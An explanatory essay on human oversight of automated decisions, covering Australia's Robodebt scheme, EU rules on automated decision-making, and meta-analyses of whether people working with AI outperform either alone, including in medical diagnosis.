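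A remote agent's job is easier than the safety driver's in one respect, because each question takes a few seconds of attention and a tired agent can leave the pool while others take the requests. The safety driver had to stay alert through hours when the car mostly drove itself, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated factories. But unlike Waymo's agents, the safety driver could have acted without waiting for a request from the software.

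Waymo is still testing on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel to catch closures that the software misses. Such closures are rare, so the specialists will have nothing to correct most of the time. The company can check their attention with cameras and limit the length of their shifts, but it will also need to know how quickly they react when the software fails.

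## Robodebt: an automated rule without a human check

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software could demand thousands of dollars from someone without any member of staff looking at the case. The software used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It spread a person's income evenly over the year, and the government treated the result as proof of a debt. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on this calculation.

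### How staff handled mismatches before 2015

Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, pays income support by the fortnight. Recipients who work report what they earned in each fortnight, and the more they earn, the less they receive. Employers also report pay to the tax office, but as a total for the financial year or the part of it the person worked.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records since 2004. The comparison turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. A mismatch could mean that someone had hidden earnings, or that they had earned the money in months when they weren't claiming benefits.

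The department ranked the mismatches by risk, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest each year. If necessary, a compliance officer contacted the recipient and asked for payslips. If that didn't settle it, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer and calculated any debt from the actual fortnightly earnings. The department's guidelines let officers spread yearly income evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried every other way to find out what the recipient earned in each one.

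This simple routing rule worked fairly well. A high-risk mismatch was a good reason to investigate, because only about 20% of investigations ended without a debt, according to Glenn, whereas most sepsis alarms are false.

About 280,000 mismatches a year went unexamined because investigations cost too much. In early 2015, the department proposed examining all of them, going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

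### What the new scheme removed

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Its overview, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department stopped checking with employers and instead sent recipients a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show that the tax figures were misleading, the software averaged the income and issued a debt, often with a 10% penalty. Recipients now had to prove that they didn't owe a debt, whereas staff had previously had to establish that one existed.

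Many people could not prove their past earnings. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online and save staff time.

In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of recipients contacted the department after getting the letter, and half of those decided to go ahead with the tax figures. Together with the 60% who made no contact, this meant that the outcome in 80% of cases would depend on tax data that nobody had checked with the employer. The proportion was similar when the software took over. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging, previously the officers' last resort, to raise debts against 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people who had gone through the online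 system.

About 70% of cases in the pilot led to a debt, but that figure included debts based on averaging, so the pilot couldn't show whether those debts were right. To measure accuracy, the department would have had to compare the averaged figures with payroll records.

Robodebt expanded quickly. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

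### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June while earning nothing. They correctly report zero income in each of those 13 fortnights. The Australian financial year runs from July to June, so the tax records show A$26,000 for the year. Averaging gives

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight,

and the software concludes that the person hid A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits.

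The size of the debt depends on the income test. In a simplified version of the test, the full benefit is A$520 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × 900 = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

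A second person might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hide it while claiming benefits from January to June. The tax records look the same:

| | Worked for half the year | Worked all year and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income reported while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Actual income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |
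| Overpayment found by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

If the first person's employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the income over July to December and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

Averaging gets the annual total right, but in the first example it underestimates income by A$1,000 in each working fortnight and overestimates it by A$1,000 in each of the others. These errors don't cancel out when the debt is calculated, because the person claimed benefits only in the fortnights when the estimate was too high. Since people tend to claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, the rule was likely to err against them. Glenn found cases of this and cases where it erred in their favour.

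Unlike flu levels, a casual worker's earnings may change completely from one fortnight to the next, so a one-line rule predicts them poorly. The law also based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so a rule that was accurate on average across many people would still not have been enough.

Deanna Amato, who worked in local government, became the best-known example. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Centrelink spread Amato's income over the whole of 2011–12 and demanded A$2,754. The agency sent eight letters to an old address, then took a tax refund of A$1,709.87. After Amato went to court, Centrelink asked Amato's former employer and bank for information and found that the overpayment was A$1.48.

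### Selecting cases and deciding them

Both people in the table deserve the same inquiry because the mismatch is the same. If the department uses the mismatch only to select cases, its mistake about the first person leads to a letter and a request to the employer. If it uses the mismatch to decide the case, the same mistake costs that person A$5,850 or more. The rule is equally accurate in both uses, but nothing corrects its mistakes when it decides the case.

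Extending the rule to every mismatch probably also made it less accurate. Staff had been investigating the cases most likely to involve a debt. Glenn pointed out that the later cases might include more mismatches that weren't debts. The Royal Commission's overview adds that the 20,000 cases already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

The department had little financial reason to keep the employer check. The routing rule for card payments works because the shop pays for its own mistakes, but when the department raised a false debt, the recipient bore the loss and the department might even collect the money. If an organisation counts such losses as zero, no review is ever worth its cost. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and that saving depended on reducing the work of its staff.

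### Warnings from staff, lawyers and tribunals

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, also raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing.

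Staff who handled the debts objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people and retired in 2017 after nobody acted, according to The Canberra Times. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the Royal Commission that staff got no training in how to review averaged debts and that the explanation which used to accompany a debt was missing, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that whenever staff raised concerns, they were told "the system was working as intended".

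The department's records made the problem look smaller than it was. The department reported that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it sent. Glenn thought the figure was low partly because staff resolved many problems by recalculating the debt without recording a complaint. One woman's debt fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55 in this way. Each correction was evidence of how well the averaging rule worked, but the department didn't use the corrections to test the rule.

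Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, also cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department followed each ruling for the person concerned, did not appeal, and kept averaging other recipients' income. The first level of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

### The court defeat and its cost

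In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the government never had the advice finalised. When a recipient sued in 2019, the department recalculated that person's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Another recipient, Amato, also sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the tax refund were all unlawful. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports that the court's order, which both sides had agreed to, called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

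In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person's income was steady. The declaration concerns how the government reached its decision, so a debt could be invalid even if the recipient had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many of those affected really owed money, or how many of the true debts were large enough to be worth collecting.

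Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since agreed to these payments:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds, announced in 2020 | A$746 million |
| First class action settlement, 2021 | A$112 million |
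| Second settlement, approved in June 2026: compensation | up to A$475 million |
| Second settlement: legal and administrative costs | up to A$73.5 million |

The refunds returned people's own money. The two settlements are in addition to the refunds and could reach A$660.5 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

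New evidence led to the second settlement. In 2021, Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which the claimants used to allege that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The parties settled, so no court tried that claim.

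The Royal Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

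The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted the welfare service to consult frontline staff when designing programmes, and to review and respond to their feedback. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear way to seek a review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Its recommendations on automation don't require a person to approve each decision.

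### European law on automated decisions

European law requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, lists the exceptions: the person has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law explicitly allows it. If an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

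Article 22 applies to a simple rule as much as to a learned model. In the EU, it would have applied to a debt that software calculated and issued after a recipient failed to reply. A government could have tried to use the exception for decisions authorised by law, but only by passing a law with suitable safeguards. In Australia, that would have meant asking parliament to approve averaging, a step the Cabinet proposal avoided.

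The weakness of these protections is that they cover only decisions that are "solely" automated. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that people can lose them once a human takes part in the decision, and that organisations may say little about what the human does. An agency might therefore hire someone just to click "approve". Britain's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it is.

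The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, both companies could have avoided Article 22, SCHUFA because it didn't decide on the loan and the lender because its staff were involved.

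The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having a person sign off on the software's output. Courts must still judge how heavily that person relied on the score, which is hard to measure. A high approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, as with programmers' permission prompts.

The EU's AI Act tries to make the human check effective. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies will have to comply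 by December 2027.

The AI Act classes many systems for granting or reclaiming welfare benefits as high-risk, but it would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly figure is such a rule. A government could therefore face stricter duties for using a learned model that predicts overpayments accurately than for using a formula that produces false debts.

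### Green's objection and the replies

Robodebt also gives a reason to doubt that requiring a human check would have helped. The software wasn't ready for the scheme's first year, from July 2015, so compliance officers handled about 100,000 cases themselves. They no longer asked employers for payroll records, and if a recipient didn't respond, they averaged the tax data by hand. This method was as invalid then as it was later, when the software took over.

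Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that legal requirements for human oversight can do harm. Green claims that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent are one example. Green also claims that the policies legitimise bad systems, because an agency that might have had to defend a flawed algorithm can instead point to the human reviewer and avoid responsibility for the harm.

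The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt had this effect, even though it reviewed the whole scheme rather than individual cases. Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The arithmetic was correct, but the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown whether a debt existed. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

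Green would rely on institutional checks rather than individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. This addresses the fault in Robodebt more directly, because the problem was the rule itself rather than how it was applied to particular people. But the proposal depends on honest disclosure. Officials concealed averaging from Cabinet and misled the Ombudsman, and they might have misled the public too.

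Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers fail when they lack time, information or authority. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is often unreliable but argues that its quality depends on working relationships. Reviewers need colleagues to consult, developers who will change the system, and contact with the people affected. Banks does not test this theory, but it fits Baker's account, in which the review officers could not get an explanation of the debts or persuade anyone to change the method.

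Robodebt's own history allows a rough comparison of reviewers in different positions:

| Reviewers | What they had to go on | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers before 2015 | Payslips and employers' payroll records | The debt, including dropping it |
| Compliance officers, 2015–16 | Tax totals and whatever the recipient sent | Little if the recipient didn't reply |
| Internal review officers | Debts with no explanation | Individual debts |
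| Tribunal members | Evidence and legal argument in each case | Individual debts |

The record of officers before 2015 supports the reply. They had the right information and the power to act on it, and they dropped about one case in five. They also had time, because the department sent them only 20,000 cases a year. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times as many. Reviewing each of those the old way would have removed most of the expected savings, so a law requiring proper review would in practice have forced the department to keep selecting cases.

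The tribunal shows that the power to decide single cases isn't always enough. Its members understood what was wrong with averaging and could cancel any debt that came before them, but most recipients never appealed. Their decisions would have protected everyone else only if the department had treated a series of similar reversals as a reason to suspend the rule.

The department could also have tested the rule before sending any letters. Officers had spent years collecting payroll records for the cases they investigated, so it could have applied averaging to a sample of those cases and compared each result with the debt the officer had calculated from actual earnings.

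## How often a person with an AI beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from papers that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, dating from January 2020 to June 2023. These covered 106 experiments, which gave 370 separate results because many tested several designs or used several measures.

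### Helping a person and beating the better of the two

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and the person is right 80% of the time with the AI's advice. The AI has helped the person, but the organisation would do better to let the AI decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the improvement over the person augmentation. They speak of synergy only if the pair beats both the person and the AI. If H, A and C are the scores of the human, the AI and the combination, then

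augmentation means C > H

synergy means C > max(H, A).

On average across the 370 results, people working with an AI did better than people alone, which is called augmentation. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, so there was no synergy. Augmentation is what matters to an organisation that must have a person decide, for legal or ethical reasons, while synergy matters to one that is free to choose between a person, an AI and both.

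A gain over the person alone is easy to confuse with a gain over the better of the two. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that working with an AI raised people's scores by 16 to 24 percentage points and calls this synergy, but its benchmark is the person alone. One of the two AI models in the study scored below the typical person, so for that model the gain was probably also a gain over the better of the two. When the AI is stronger than the person, the pair can beat the person and still do worse than the AI alone.

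Vaccaro and colleagues at first called augmentation "weak synergy". They changed the name after a reviewer objected, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that Google, Word and PowerPoint also make people perform better and nobody calls that synergy.

### The size of the loss

The average effect on synergy was a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a slight correction for small samples. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scores 2.3 points below the better of the two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For augmentation, g was 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same test.

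The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, not how much results vary between designs, and they vary widely. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, a person with an AI beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 results, or 44%. The researchers' statistical model implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. The average therefore does not reliably predict whether a particular hospital or shop would gain from a combination.

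The test for synergy is also slightly harsh, because the better of the two is chosen after the results are known, whereas an organisation has to decide in advance which one to rely on. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the two together have to beat that score.

### Deciding, creating and who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied with conditions such as the type of task. The average effect was −0.27 when people had to choose from a set of options or estimate a number, and 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to show that the gain was real, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant.

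The researchers think this is because creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. A person may have the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

It mattered even more who was better alone. When the person was better, the average effect was 0.46, so the pair beat both. When the AI was better, as it was in about two-thirds of the results, the effect was −0.54. An experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong shows both patterns. Participants saw an AI's answers while they identified fake hotel reviews or classified images of birds:

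| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the different outcomes. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation fits this. It assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that the person changes an answer only when the two disagree. On those assumptions, exactly one of them was right on about 36% of the birds. To reach 90% overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of these cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. For the reviews, exactly one was right in about 48% of cases, and people picked the right answer in about 60% of those,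 compared with 69% if they had always trusted the AI. But some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of item, which may have made the choice easier.

### Advice, practice and rare disasters

In more than 95% of the designs, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about advice but says almost nothing about routing. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work:

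| Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies the images on which it expects to beat a person, who gets the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Therapists correct the features an AI uses to assess patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| AI drafts a summary and a person edits it (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The image experiment directly tested routing, and the person and AI together clearly beat either one alone. But dividing the work isn't enough by itself. In the summary experiment, people wrote better summaries than the AI, so starting from its draft held them back. The average effect across these experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero.

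Most participants also had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, people judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. The average effect was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

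The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with an effect of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This could be part of the reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since people can't learn which explanations to believe if they never see the right answer. However, only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random. Feedback may be necessary on some tasks, but it doesn't guarantee synergy. The fact-checkers who judged statements with GPT-4o's help learned the right answer after each one, and in the second stage they still did slightly worse than the AI alone.

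Another reviewer for the journal made the more basic objection that average accuracy hardly reflects rare, disastrous errors. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear such errors. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. Ten of the errors cost $50,000 each and the other 190 cost $100 each, for a total of $519,000. A person checking the decisions catches five of the expensive errors but introduces 100 new cheap ones. The meta-analysis would count this as a loss because accuracy falls from 98% to about 97%, even though the cost of errors falls to $279,000.

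Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. Their pooled result is unchanged, because it depends on what the original experimenters measured. The objection also doesn't show that people catch the rare disasters. The testers in the coding sessions approved most of the dangerous commands planted there.

The meta-analysis also leaves out work that AI can't do alone. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software flagged possible growths to doctors during colonoscopies. The share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software can't perform a colonoscopy, so there is no AI-alone score for comparison. Short experiments also miss slower effects. In another colonoscopy study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%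 after they began using AI routinely, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI was the cause.

### The same test with generative AI

The AI systems in the 2024 analysis are old. Results seemed to improve over time, with average effects of −0.56 for 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Results were also better with deep-learning systems, where the effect was close to zero, than with simpler models. These findings made it reasonable to hope that the loss would disappear with newer AI.

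It has not done so yet. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 results:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
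| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether the person was needed. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, but it was still statistically significant.

The new analysis casts some doubt on the earlier finding that pairs do best when the person is stronger than the AI. With generative AI, pairs had a wide lead over people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. In the latter case the person was the better of the two, so pairs had no wide lead over the better of the two either. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task looks more promising. Experiments that did this had better results compared with both people alone and the better of the two, though they may also have differed from the others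 in other ways.

Automating the analysis could have introduced errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's.

### Doctors with language models

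The stronger partner can change quickly, as it has in medical diagnosis. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which earlier generative models were right 52.1% of the time and expert physicians were much more accurate. In more recent trials, the AI alone has usually scored higher than the doctors.

A 2024 trial gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, graders scored the physicians on their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next tests they proposed. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*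 notes that the trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, and that its results are compatible with anything from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case independently. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The paper reports no significant difference between the AI and the clinicians who used it, but the trial was too small to rule out a gap of five points.

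The structured comparison may have helped clinicians use more of the AI's knowledge than GPT-4's users did. But the two trials used different cases and scoring, so only an experiment that tested both designs together could confirm this. Only the 2025 trial found a clear benefit to doctors from using the AI, and doctors with the AI did not score higher than the AI alone in either trial.

In a trial with 92 physicians and five written cases, GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 points, but each case took about two minutes longer. The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which neither a plain answer nor a list of five possible diagnoses made physicians significantly more accurate than those without advice. Training may not protect doctors from bad advice. In a trial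 Sánchez describes, a model's errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

### MAI-DxO and the room left for a doctor

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

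According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), specialists would normally handle the difficult cases, but the study did not include any specialists. The gap between MAI-DxO and those specialists is therefore probably smaller than the gap the study found. The study also did not test doctors working with the system, so it can't show whether the two together would have done better or worse than 83%.

The figures do show what a doctor would have to achieve. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and k the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The doctor improves on the AI only if

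(1 − a)f > ak.

For a doctor who spoils 5% of the AI's right answers, the requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Share of its errors the doctor must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 73% | 14% |
| 83% | 24% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

Generalists who solve 36% of such difficult cases alone might not be able to correct a quarter of MAI-DxO's errors on them, but specialists might. A doctor seeing a real patient might also notice something that the simulated cases leave out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study. To measure synergy there, the researchers would have to score the doctors alone, the system alone and the two together on comparable patients.
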